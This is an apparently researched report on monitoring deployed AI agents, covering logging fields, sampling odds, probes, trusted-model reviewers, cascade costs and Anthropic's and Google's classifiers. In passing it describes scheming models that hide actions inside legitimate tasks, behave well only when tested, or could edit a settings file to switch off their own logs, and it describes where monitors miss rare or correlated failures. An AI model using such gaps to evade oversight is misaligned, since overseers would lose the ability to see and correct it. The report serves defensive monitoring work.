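# Monitoring AI systems in large-scale commercial use, and who pays for it

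## What runtime monitoring is and who can see what an AI does

Runtime monitoring means recording and checking what an AI system does during real use. It includes the logs a company keeps of its chatbot's conversations, automated filters that scan requests for misuse, alerts that go off when an AI agent opens a file it has no reason to open, and human review of flagged cases. An agent here means an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email, usually over many steps. Software firms monitored their running systems long before modern AI, and they call this observability. AI systems are harder to monitor, partly because the same input can produce different behaviour at different times.

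Testing before release is separate from runtime monitoring. The developer, the company that trains the model, runs benchmarks and staged attacks in a controlled setting to decide whether the model is fit to release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why this testing is not enough. Outputs vary from run to run. No test set reproduces the variety of real requests, or the mix of servers, tools and users around a working product. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use. Test awareness is a particular problem for anyone worried about control, because tests would not catch a model that behaved well only while being tested.

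Engineers can restrict an agent instead of monitoring it, by giving it few permissions and running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, agree that such limits matter but argue that relying on them alone means assuming somebody predicted the failure. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

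### What the monitoring is for

People who say they "monitor" an AI system can mean quite different things by it. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort the work into six categories, each with its own question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: does it give consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and is its output good?
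- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

A model acting against its operator's wishes is a security concern, though it doesn't fit neatly within the formal definition of security monitoring. That definition refers to adversarial attacks and misuse, which suggests a hostile person outside the system. Yet the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to security monitoring is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI itself. One workshop participant asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert the monitoring around it, behaviour the field calls scheming. Unlike an outside attacker, a scheming model doesn't have to break in, because it already has valid credentials, and it can disguise its actions as part of a legitimate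 task.

Monitoring in the other categories may pick up signs of such a model by accident. Deliberately poor work would look like a drop in functionality, and an agent running unapproved copies of itself might show up in the computing bill. But nobody working on those categories is looking for deception, so a firm could run a respectable programme covering five of the six and still have nothing aimed at loss of control. The NIST categories also rest on what practitioners and authors told the agency up to mid-2025. They list concerns and don't measure how much monitoring companies do.

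### One action and the four parties to it

Whether an organisation could notice a model misbehaving depends on which records it holds. Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product. It rents the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

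A customer asks for a refund. The deployer's software sends the model that message, along with its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model may run on the developer's own servers or on those of a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power. The model returns text requesting a call to the refund tool with a certain booking number and amount. No money has moved yet. The deployer's software reads the text, applies whatever permissions the deployer has set, and calls a payment firm, the tool provider. The payment firm makes the refund and returns a confirmation, which the software includes in its next message to the model. Each turn of this loop is a step. A session is the whole piece of work, from first request to last output, and a trace is the ordered record of a session.

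| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text of each request and reply that it serves; the model's internal workings; traffic from many customers | Whether the refund went through; which requests form one session; later review by the customer's staff |
| Cloud host | Accounts, computing load and network connections; the text too, if it serves the model and its contract allows | The purpose of the work; what happened at the tool |
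| Deployer | The full trace, the user's account, tool results, later complaints | The internal workings of a rented model; other companies' traffic |
| Tool provider | The call, the credentials behind it and its real effect | The conversation that led to the call; often, whether an agent or a person made it |

Developers see less of what their models do than outsiders tend to assume. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a customer's staff later checked the work. But Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because there it is also the deployer.

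Sessions matter because a harmful course of action can consist of steps that each look ordinary. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and sending an attachment are each normal, but a reviewer who sees all three together has reason to investigate a possible data theft. The deployer is best placed to see them together, but it sees only its own traffic. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that an alignment failure in a widely used model carries over to every agent that runs on it. If the same odd behaviour appeared once at each of fifty companies, each company might attribute it to chance. The developer could see the pattern if it was looking and its contracts allowed it to look.

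Commercial demands and privacy law often restrict the records available for monitoring. Business customers want assurance that their supplier keeps no copy of confidential text, and developers compete to give it. OpenAI launched a service called Private Intelligence in September 2026. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, describes the service as able to carry out safety review without storing content. An automated check can review text as it passes through, but an investigator who wants to go back to last month's conversations will have much less to work with. Privacy law also limits sharing, since activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the result for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank is willing to pay for full records, they are scattered among companies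 that do not share them.

Deployers also cannot see all of their staff's AI use. Staff with an approved AI tool at work may still put some questions to a chatbot on a personal account, and participants in the NIST workshops called this a real obstacle. The employer has no record of those sessions.

Developers cannot monitor open-weight models that others run on their own. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately, which is called self-hosting. No requests go back to the developer, so it has nothing to log, no account to suspend and no way to withdraw a faulty version. One participant told NIST that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." A self-hosting deployer can see more than a company that rents a model, because it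 can inspect the model's internal activity as well as its text, but it decides whether to do so. If it keeps no records, the only outside evidence is whatever tool providers and the operator of a rented data centre happen to notice.

### How much there is to watch

In the third quarter of 2026, Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of about three-quarters of an English word) a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. The rate had risen 40% in three months, and a year earlier it was 7 billion a minute. These figures come from Alphabet's results, as compiled by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, and OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

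Agents are harder to count, partly because people disagree on what qualifies as one. Stein instead looked at the tools they use, collecting 177,436 from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside software. He sorted them into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use.

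This estimate is based on downloads of the 3,854 servers that had download figures. Stein could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it, and the data exclude companies' private tools. Much of the rise comes from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which count as action tools even if the agent only reads with them. Software work accounts for 90% of the downloads. The 65% figure is therefore rough, though the direction is plausible. The rise matters for control because, as Stein notes, a misaligned agent that has only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot act.

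Anthropic could examine actual tool calls. For its February 2026 study, it took a random sample of 998,481 from its public API and had Claude classify each one from the surrounding context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is consistent with Stein's 65%, because most actions that change something, such as editing a file, can be undone.

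Most of the study's caveats make its results less reassuring. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. To protect privacy, the analysis dropped any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, so the results could not show rare behaviour, which is the kind that matters for worries about AI takeover. Other errors may make the results look more worrying than they should, because several of the most alarming groups of actions were probably security tests, and an agent that looked unsupervised may have had a reviewer whom Anthropic could not see.

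Anthropic could measure whole sessions in Claude Code, where the agent's median stretch of unbroken work was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action about twice as often as newcomers did, but they also interrupted it more. These figures describe early 2026, and both the models and the volume of use have changed considerably since.

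### Two claims about money

People disagree about whether the market will pay for monitoring on this scale. Some argue that wide commercial use will fund good monitoring. On this view, customers such as banks need to trace their agents' mistakes, so they buy logs and checks. Developers can spread the cost of better monitors over many requests, and records kept for debugging and billing can also expose a misbehaving model. Others argue that competition pushes firms to cut monitoring, because checks add expense and delay, rivals that skip them can charge less, and much of the damage from a missed failure falls on people outside the sale. Participants in the NIST workshops named both cost and competitive pressure as barriers, and Srikumar and Nguyen write that what enterprises monitor currently depends more on engineering budgets than on risk. The disagreement matters to the debate over AI takeover,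 the scenario in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain so much control that people can no longer correct or stop them. Each task a society hands to AI systems gives them more access and makes switching them off more disruptive. Supervision can grow with that dependence if commercial use pays for it, but will fall behind if competition leads firms to cut it.

### Three measures and an example deployment

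Judging either claim requires a way to measure how well a monitor works. A monitor is any automated check that scores an action or a session for a problem. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually bad. Precision also depends on how rare bad cases are, so a monitor with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have very low precision.

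The arithmetic here and in later sections uses a hypothetical deployment with assumed figures. A deployer runs one million agent sessions a day. Each session takes 50 steps and uses 200,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at one dollar per million tokens. The daily total is 50 million steps and 200 billion tokens, and the model bill is $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. This deployment is large for a single business, but it would account for less than half of one per cent of the traffic through Google's APIs.

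Suppose that 100 of the day's million sessions are bad, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If every step is a tool call and Anthropic's proportions hold, the agents take about 400,000 irreversible actions a day, and at least 13.5 million steps go ahead with no human involved.

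## Choosing what to log and how long to keep it

A useful log lets someone work out, weeks later, what an agent did and on whose authority. For the travel company's refund agent, the record of each refund needs these fields.

| Field | In the refund example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and the standing instructions | What did people ask for, and did some other text steer the agent? |
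| Model and version | The model requested, the model that answered, the agent's software version | Did behaviour change after an update, and which other sessions ran on that version? |
| Tool call and arguments | Refund tool, booking number, $310 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Approval | The rule or person that allowed the call | Why did nothing stop it? |
| Result | The payment firm's confirmation or error | Did the money move, and can the company get it back? |
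| Data touched | The booking file and card details | Whose information might have leaked? |
| Identity | The agent, the customer's account, the credential used | What else did the same agent or account do? |

The log needs to record both the model the deployer requested and the model that answered, because they may differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source effort to give these logs a common format, has a separate field for each. Another field identifies the database or website an agent used but not the customer records it opened, so the deployer also needs the database's own access log. The fields for an agent's run identify the agent but not the person it was working for, so the deployer has to add the person's identity. Anthropic does this in Claude Code by including a user identifier and a session identifier in each record.

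### Spans and shared formats

Software records each operation as a span, which holds a name, start and end times, and details like those in the table. Each span also has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and a trace identifier shared with related spans. An investigator can use these identifiers to rebuild the work as a tree. In Claude Code, model requests and tool calls sit beneath the user prompt that led to them. Each tool call has one span for waiting for permission and another for running the tool. If the agent starts a subagent to do part of the task, the subagent's spans sit beneath the call that launched it. Each new prompt starts a new tree, so an investigator needs the session identifier to join the trees into a full record.

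A monitor can search these records only if it uses the right field names, and the names are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release in their new repository on 21 August 2026. The database company Greptime (2026) lists the changes between versions, including a new name for the field that records the model's provider. A monitor that searched for the old name would find nothing in newer records and might raise no alarm. OpenTelemetry asked that existing tools keep their old version of the conventions as the default, so one company can easily have records in both versions.

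Large vendors are adopting the format anyway. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export of full agent sessions. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export from its Claude Platform in October. But a talk listing for Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption as uneven. One reason is the labour involved. Each new agent framework needs its own recording code, which takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing a team of AI agents that does much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code. This could make good records cheaper. It also means that AI agents help decide what people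 can see of AI agents' activity, so the engineers' review matters more than it would for ordinary code.

### Sessions that cross several companies

Companies can link their records into a single trace only if each request carries the trace identifier and the next company records it. Claude Code puts the identifier in a standard header when it connects directly to Anthropic's API, but not when it connects to third-party providers. By default, it also omits the header when a customer routes requests through a proxy server, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise.

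Other gaps come from what each company chooses to record. AWS's *Monitoring and logging* explains that when customers use the Claude Platform through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its audit service logs only workspace and vault operations by default. Customers must turn on logging for model calls themselves and pay extra for it. LangChain, which makes tools for building and tracing agents, does not yet fully trace subagents that run on Anthropic's managed service and captures only top-level session events. Some companies send all their model traffic through a gateway, a single checkpoint that can log it. Wang, writing for a company that sells one, acknowledges that a gateway misses planning, local tool use and any call that goes around it.

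In the refund example, the payment firm has a record of a refund and a credential but probably no trace identifier. An investigator can match the two companies' records by booking number, amount and time. This works for one disputed refund but is slow and error-prone for thousands. If the travel company puts its trace identifier in the payment's reference field, the investigator can match the records exactly.

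### Everything or a sample

A deployer can shrink its logs by keeping a random 1% of sessions, which is usually plenty for quality control. If 5% of the example deployment's sessions contain a mistake, an estimate from a sample of 10,000 sessions a day will normally be within half a percentage point of the true rate.

Random sampling works badly for rare, serious events. If 1% of sessions are sampled and ten a day are bad, the chance of capturing at least one bad session on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. On average it takes about ten days to capture the first, by which time about a hundred bad sessions have run. With only one bad session a week, the average wait is nearly two years. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a captured session as bad. If an agent spreads a theft over three sessions, the chance that the sample includes all three is one in a million.

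Deployers can do better by choosing sessions according to what happened in them, but they can't know this when a session starts. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should have ready for sampling decisions at the start of an operation: the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server. None of these shows how the operation will end. A deployer can instead hold each session's records until it finishes, then keep every session with an error, a refused permission or an irreversible action, plus a random sample of the rest. In the example deployment, no more than 400,000 of the million daily sessions would contain an irreversible action. The random sample is still necessary because the rules cover only problems that somebody anticipated.

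Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity as a precedent. Network operators use protocols such as NetFlow to log, for example, one packet (a small chunk of network data) in 1,000. A thief who copies out a gigabyte in 1,500-byte packets sends about 670,000 packets, so about 670 end up in the sample. A ten-packet command to a hacked machine has a 1% chance of appearing in it. Sampling therefore works for detecting harms that involve a lot of traffic. An AI agent can delete a database with one tool call, which sampling could easily miss, as it could the ten-packet command.

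Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend logging high-stakes deployments more heavily, so an agent that checks loan applications would be logged more than one that summarises meetings. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, but a model that misbehaves deliberately could do so wherever logging is thinnest. Deployers should therefore base the level of logging on what the agent is able to do as well as its assigned job. For example, a meeting summariser with access to the whole company's email also needs heavy logging.

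### Text, metadata and reasoning

Metadata is everything about a step except its content, such as times, token counts, tool names and identifiers. It can reveal that an agent is suddenly working at night, costing three times as much or calling a tool it never used before. It can't show whether a refund was justified, because that depends on what the customer wrote.

Monitoring tools usually record metadata by default and leave out prompts and outputs. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and outputs optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Anthropic leaves tracing off by default in Claude Code, and even when it is on, the traces hide prompt text and tool content unless an administrator changes further settings. These defaults protect privacy but can stop later checks from working. Fiddler, a monitoring vendor, automatically scores Claude Code prompts for safety.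 When prompt capture is off, its scorer grades the placeholder word "REDACTED" instead, so a manager could see a reassuring score for a prompt that was never checked.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring this text for signs of unsafe plans. The text can help an investigator tell whether an agent misread a booking or meant to pay the wrong person, although it may not reflect what drove the action. But it is long and may contain private details or guesses about the customer. A company that rents a model can log only the reasoning that the developer returns, so deployers often have no choice. OpenClaw, an agent framework, excludes reasoning and standing instructions from the traces it exports, even with content capture on. For anyone worried about loss of control, reasoning is among the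 more valuable things to keep, at least for sessions with irreversible actions.

### Storage costs and retention

The example deployment handles 200 billion tokens a day, or 800 gigabytes (GB) of text at about four bytes a token. If each of the 50 million steps produces two one-kilobyte spans, one for the model call and one for the tool call, metadata adds 100 GB.

Much of the text is repetition, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of a session's 50 steps adds the same amount of text, a deployer that stores each message only once needs about 31 GB of text storage a day instead of 800 GB.

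Prices vary by vendor and contract. The table uses assumed prices of two cents per GB per month for storage and a one-time charge of 50 cents per GB for indexing, which makes records searchable. It shows the yearly cost once the store holds a full year of records.

| What the deployer keeps | New data per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every request and reply in full, with metadata | 900 GB | $243,000 |
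| Each message once, with metadata | 131 GB | $35,000 |
| Metadata only | 100 GB | $27,000 |
| A 1% sample of the full records | 9 GB | $2,400 |

Even the most expensive option costs a third of one per cent of the $73 million model bill. If indexing cost ten times as much, the total would be about $1.7 million, a little over 2%. Screenshots and other images would add a lot. For text, these figures suggest that storage is not the obstacle, although Srikumar and Nguyen write that the costs of retaining and processing complete logs become impractical. Sampling saves little money compared with the information it leaves out. The larger costs are more likely to be the engineers who build the logging and the people and models that examine the results.

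Long retention is useful because people often discover problems late. If a deployer keeps records for 30 days and finds a fault that began 90 days ago, it has lost the first 60 days of evidence. Old records also let it run an improved monitor over past sessions. Rao and colleagues add that some declines in performance become visible only over long observation. But every extra month of text increases what a thief could steal. Since metadata is less revealing, a deployer might keep text for 30 days and metadata for a year, and hold flagged sessions until an investigation ends. Laws may require a longer period, and some customers' contracts forbid keeping text at all.

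### Privacy limits

An agent's logs can hold more personal information than a chatbot's, because the agent copies whatever it reads into them. A refund trace might include an irrelevant passport number from the booking file. Deleting names doesn't fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research on agent identifiers which found that an outsider could work out who an agent's user was from timestamps and details of the agent's activity.

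Filtering also destroys evidence. If the travel company removes account numbers, it can no longer check whether a refund went to the right account. It could instead replace each number with the same code every time, so that it could spot fifty refunds to one account without exposing the account number. Someone has to protect the key that links codes to accounts, and the company should log who reads the logs. Wang advises deployers to decide, before turning on content capture, what to filter, where records may go, how long to keep them and who may retrieve them.

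### Missing, altered and unread logs

Logs can go missing without anyone noticing. Some companies have Claude Code run a small script that supplies the credentials for sending records. According to Anthropic, if the script fails, the company's log store receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Claude Code can also record a tool's output in a trace, but only when the call succeeds. An investigator may care most about the failed calls, such as an attempt to open a forbidden file. By default, Claude Code also truncates content at 60 kilobytes, though it marks the cut and notes the original length.

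A deployer can find many gaps in its logs by comparing them with its bills. If the developer charges the example deployment for 50 million model calls and the log store holds 49.5 million, half a million calls went unrecorded.

Alteration is the more serious failure when misbehaviour is deliberate. A coding agent often runs on the same machine as the software that records it. In Claude Code, a settings file stored with a project's code can switch off a category of records unless an administrator has locked that setting. An agent with permission to edit the file could in principle switch off those records for later sessions. Administrators can also fix where records are sent, so that a developer's own settings cannot redirect them. More generally, the deployer should send records promptly to a separate store where the agent's credentials can add entries but not change or delete them. The deployer's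 own software should write the log, including the tool's actual reply, rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did, because a separate store doesn't help if the entries were false from the start.

Even complete and accurate logs are useless if nobody examines them. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops called for more thought about what can be learned from usage records, and that one pointed out that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. Reading one day's text from the example deployment at 250 words a minute would take about 400,000 hours, even with the repetition removed.

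## Checking every action automatically

No company could pay people to read 400,000 hours of text a day, so software has to do nearly all the checking. Companies use four main kinds of monitor, and the more expensive ones generally use more context.

| Monitor | How it works | Running cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Compare text and tool calls with written patterns and limits | Close to zero | Anyone who sees the action |
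| Probe | Scores the model's internal activity while it runs | Very little arithmetic, but some load on the servers | The developer, or a deployer that hosts the model itself |
| Small trained classifier | A separate small model scores the text | Usually a modest fraction of the main model's cost | Anyone who holds the text |
| Second language model | Reads the session against written instructions and gives a verdict | From a few per cent of the main model's cost to several times that cost | Anyone who holds the text |

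### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition an engineer writes in advance. The travel company could block any refund larger than the price of the booking, or any connection to a web address outside an approved list. Rules cost almost nothing to run and always produce the same result for the same action. They suit limits that an engineer can express as a number or a list.

Rules do much worse when the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on coding-agent runs written by language models. In each run, the agent either completed its task faithfully or departed from it at a known step, for example by copying out data or giving itself extra permissions. The departures followed 127 incident patterns, some of which the researchers had seen in working agents. A monitor with 847 text patterns from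 standard security collections flagged 86% of the runs with departures, but also 78% of the faithful ones.

The timing of its alerts was no better than chance. In 23% of the rogue runs it flagged, the first alert came at the step where the agent went wrong or within the next three steps. A step chosen at random would have fallen in that range in 24% of runs. On average, the first alert came five steps too early, because commands that match a security pattern also appear in ordinary work.

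These figures come from only 216 runs. On a larger set of 1,278, the rules flagged just 19% of clean runs, while a language-model reviewer flagged 36%, up from 6% on the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had developed the rules on the same templates that produced the larger one. A false positive rate measured on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another, so deployers need to measure it on their own sessions.

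### Probes

As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which pass from one layer of the model to the next. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the standard form, which in common notation is:

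p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If w · x + b is 3, the score is 0.95, and if it is −3, the score is 0.05. Engineers find w and b by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless. They then pick a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it.

A probe adds almost no computation because it only multiplies and adds activations that the model already computes to write its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count the operations for a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. It needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000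 times as many.

A probe can produce a new score at every token, so a system can stop a reply partway through, but one stray high score could also block a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training and using a running average afterwards. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, so a probe could learn to treat harmless small talk as dangerous because the exchange later ended in harmful instructions. To prevent this, their training method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest for harm, and the harmless opening counts for little.

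The travel company can't use a probe on a rented model, because the developer doesn't give customers the activations. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. Running probes has become easier for companies that host their own models. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free library that runs probes inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models.

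### Small trained classifiers

A small trained classifier is a separate model that reads the text and does one job. It costs more to run than a probe because it has to process the text from scratch. But a deployer can run it on the output of a rented model, and it usually keeps working when the developer releases a new version.

Probes do surprisingly well compared with these classifiers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the model it protected. In later tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so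 averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or averaging two classifiers.

The main drawback of a trained classifier is that its policy is fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. A trained classifier can still be worth using for a risk that stays the same, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples could outperform a model that reasons directly from a written policy.

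### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review a session using written instructions about what to look for and give reasons for its verdict. Changing the policy means editing the instructions. The model could compare a refund with the customer's complaint and the company's refund terms, which no list of patterns could do.

In the smaller StepShield test, a reviewer using GPT-4.1-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, flagged 95% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. In 89% of the rogue runs it flagged, the first alert came at the bad step or within the next three. However, the runs were only 3 to 20 steps long, while sessions in the example deployment last 50. In the larger set, the reviewer's timing was worse on longer runs.

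The reviewer's precision also depends on how common misconduct is. If about one run in twelve were rogue, as in the StepShield test corpus, 60% of its flags would be correct. In the example deployment, with 100 bad sessions a day, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

The price of checking depends heavily on the model used. Felicia and colleagues paid $0.30 per thousand steps with GPT-4.1-mini and $15 with Claude Opus 4, which was not clearly more accurate. For the example deployment's 50 million daily steps, checking would cost $15,000 or $750,000 a day at those rates, compared with a model bill of $200,000. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that reviewing everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service.

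#### Review by a trusted model

Choosing a reviewer is harder when the aim is to catch deliberate misconduct by the model. Researchers in AI control study safeguards that should work even if a model tries to subvert them, and they often use a trusted model as the reviewer. A trusted model is one that people consider unlikely to misbehave deliberately, often because it is too weak to plan and conceal anything complicated. The reviewer reads each proposed action alongside the task and gives the action a suspicion score. The deployer can then block the most suspicious actions or send them to a person.

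The main drawback of using a weak model as the reviewer is that it may not understand what a stronger agent is doing, particularly in long technical work. The gap in ability widens if developers improve their most capable models faster than the ones they can trust. A reviewer as capable as the agent can follow the work better, but if it is the same model or a closely related one, it may have the same blind spots from training. If the agent is deliberately misbehaving, such a reviewer may be too.

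A second reviewer may add little or nothing if it shares the first one's faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad sessions. Only 4% get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% still do if they miss the same sessions. A deployer can lower this risk by mixing models from different developers or generations, although it has to pay for each one. The StepShield result for GPT-4.1-mini is encouraging for weak reviewers, but the rogue runs in that test were written by language models on request, so the result doesn't show how a weak reviewer would do against a much stronger agent that was trying to hide something.

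### The cost of a cascade

A company can pay for careful review of a few cases by using a cheap monitor to choose them. This arrangement is called a cascade. Suppose the cheap monitor costs c₁ per case and the costly one costs c₂. The cheap monitor checks all N cases and passes a share α of them to the costly one. The total is N × c₁ + αN × c₂, so the average cost per case is:

C = c₁ + α × c₂

Sending every case to the expensive monitor would cost c₂ per case, so the cascade saves money whenever c₁ is less than (1 − α) × c₂.

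Felicia and colleagues built a cascade in which the fixed rules decided the clear cases and passed uncertain steps to the GPT-4.1-mini reviewer. The rules cost nothing, and the reviewer cost $0.0003 for each of the 25.8% of steps it received, so the average cost was just under $0.00008 per step, 74% less than reviewing every step. For the example deployment, the daily cost of review would fall from $15,000 to about $3,900. The share of steps sent to the reviewer barely changed when the researchers varied the proportion of rogue runs from 1% to 20%, because most of the uncertain steps came from harmless work. A deployer can therefore estimate the cost from ordinary traffic without knowing how much misconduct there is.

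This cascade cost less than using the reviewer alone but was far less accurate. It caught 76% of rogue runs and flagged 44% of clean ones, compared with 95% and 6% for the reviewer alone. The rules could clear or flag a run without sending it to the reviewer, so the reviewer never saw many of their mistakes.

In a better design, the cheap monitor can clear a case or pass it on, but only the costly monitor can decide that a case is bad. False alarms from the cheap monitor then use some computing but don't interrupt anyone's work. The costly monitor can't catch bad cases that the cheap one clears, however. If the cheap monitor passes on 95% of bad cases and the costly one catches 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Engineers therefore set the cheap monitor to pass on cases at fairly low levels of suspicion and accept a larger α.

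### Cascades in commercial products

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on what this can save. Its first Constitutional Classifiers screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they raised compute costs by 23.7% and Claude's refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues write that these increases limited how widely the company could use the system.

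They then tried three new designs. In the first, a single classifier read the request and the reply together, because some replies only look harmful next to the request. This roughly halved the rate at which paid testers found serious weaknesses, but used 50% more compute. The second design put a smaller classifier in front of that classifier, and the third replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

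| Design | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Traffic passed to the costlier check | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate checks on request and reply | 100% | None | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | None | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | About 10% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
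| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | About 5.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cascade formula shows why the probe made such a difference. In the two-classifier design, the smaller model cost about a third as much as the larger one. With α at 10%, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger model's cost. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that, so most of the money went on first checks of harmless traffic. A probe makes those checks almost free, which reduces the total to little more than the cost of running the larger classifier on 5.5% of the traffic.

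If the earlier system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, monitoring at 3.5% of that cost adds about 0.8% (0.035 × 23.7%). This is approximate because the earlier system in the table differs from the one that added 23.7%. The system in the table refused 0.073% of live traffic, while the other refused 0.38%, so part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from changes made before the probe. The last three figures for weaknesses are based on two, five and one discoveries, too few to show that the probe design is more secure than the other two.

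Anthropic tested the final design on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, scoring requests without acting on the scores. The results give some support to the claim that commercial use can pay for monitoring. High costs and annoyed customers were commercial problems, and Anthropic responded by making the check cheaper instead of removing it. But the roughly 1% figure covers only one group of dangers.

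#### Google's probes

Google DeepMind developed a similar design for detecting cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining requests to a language model. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best results came from using Flash in less than 10% of cases, although the margins of error were wide.

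The researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the probe's threshold, because attacks are rare and interruptions annoy customers. A company mainly worried about catastrophic misuse might choose different weights and find that a different design works best.

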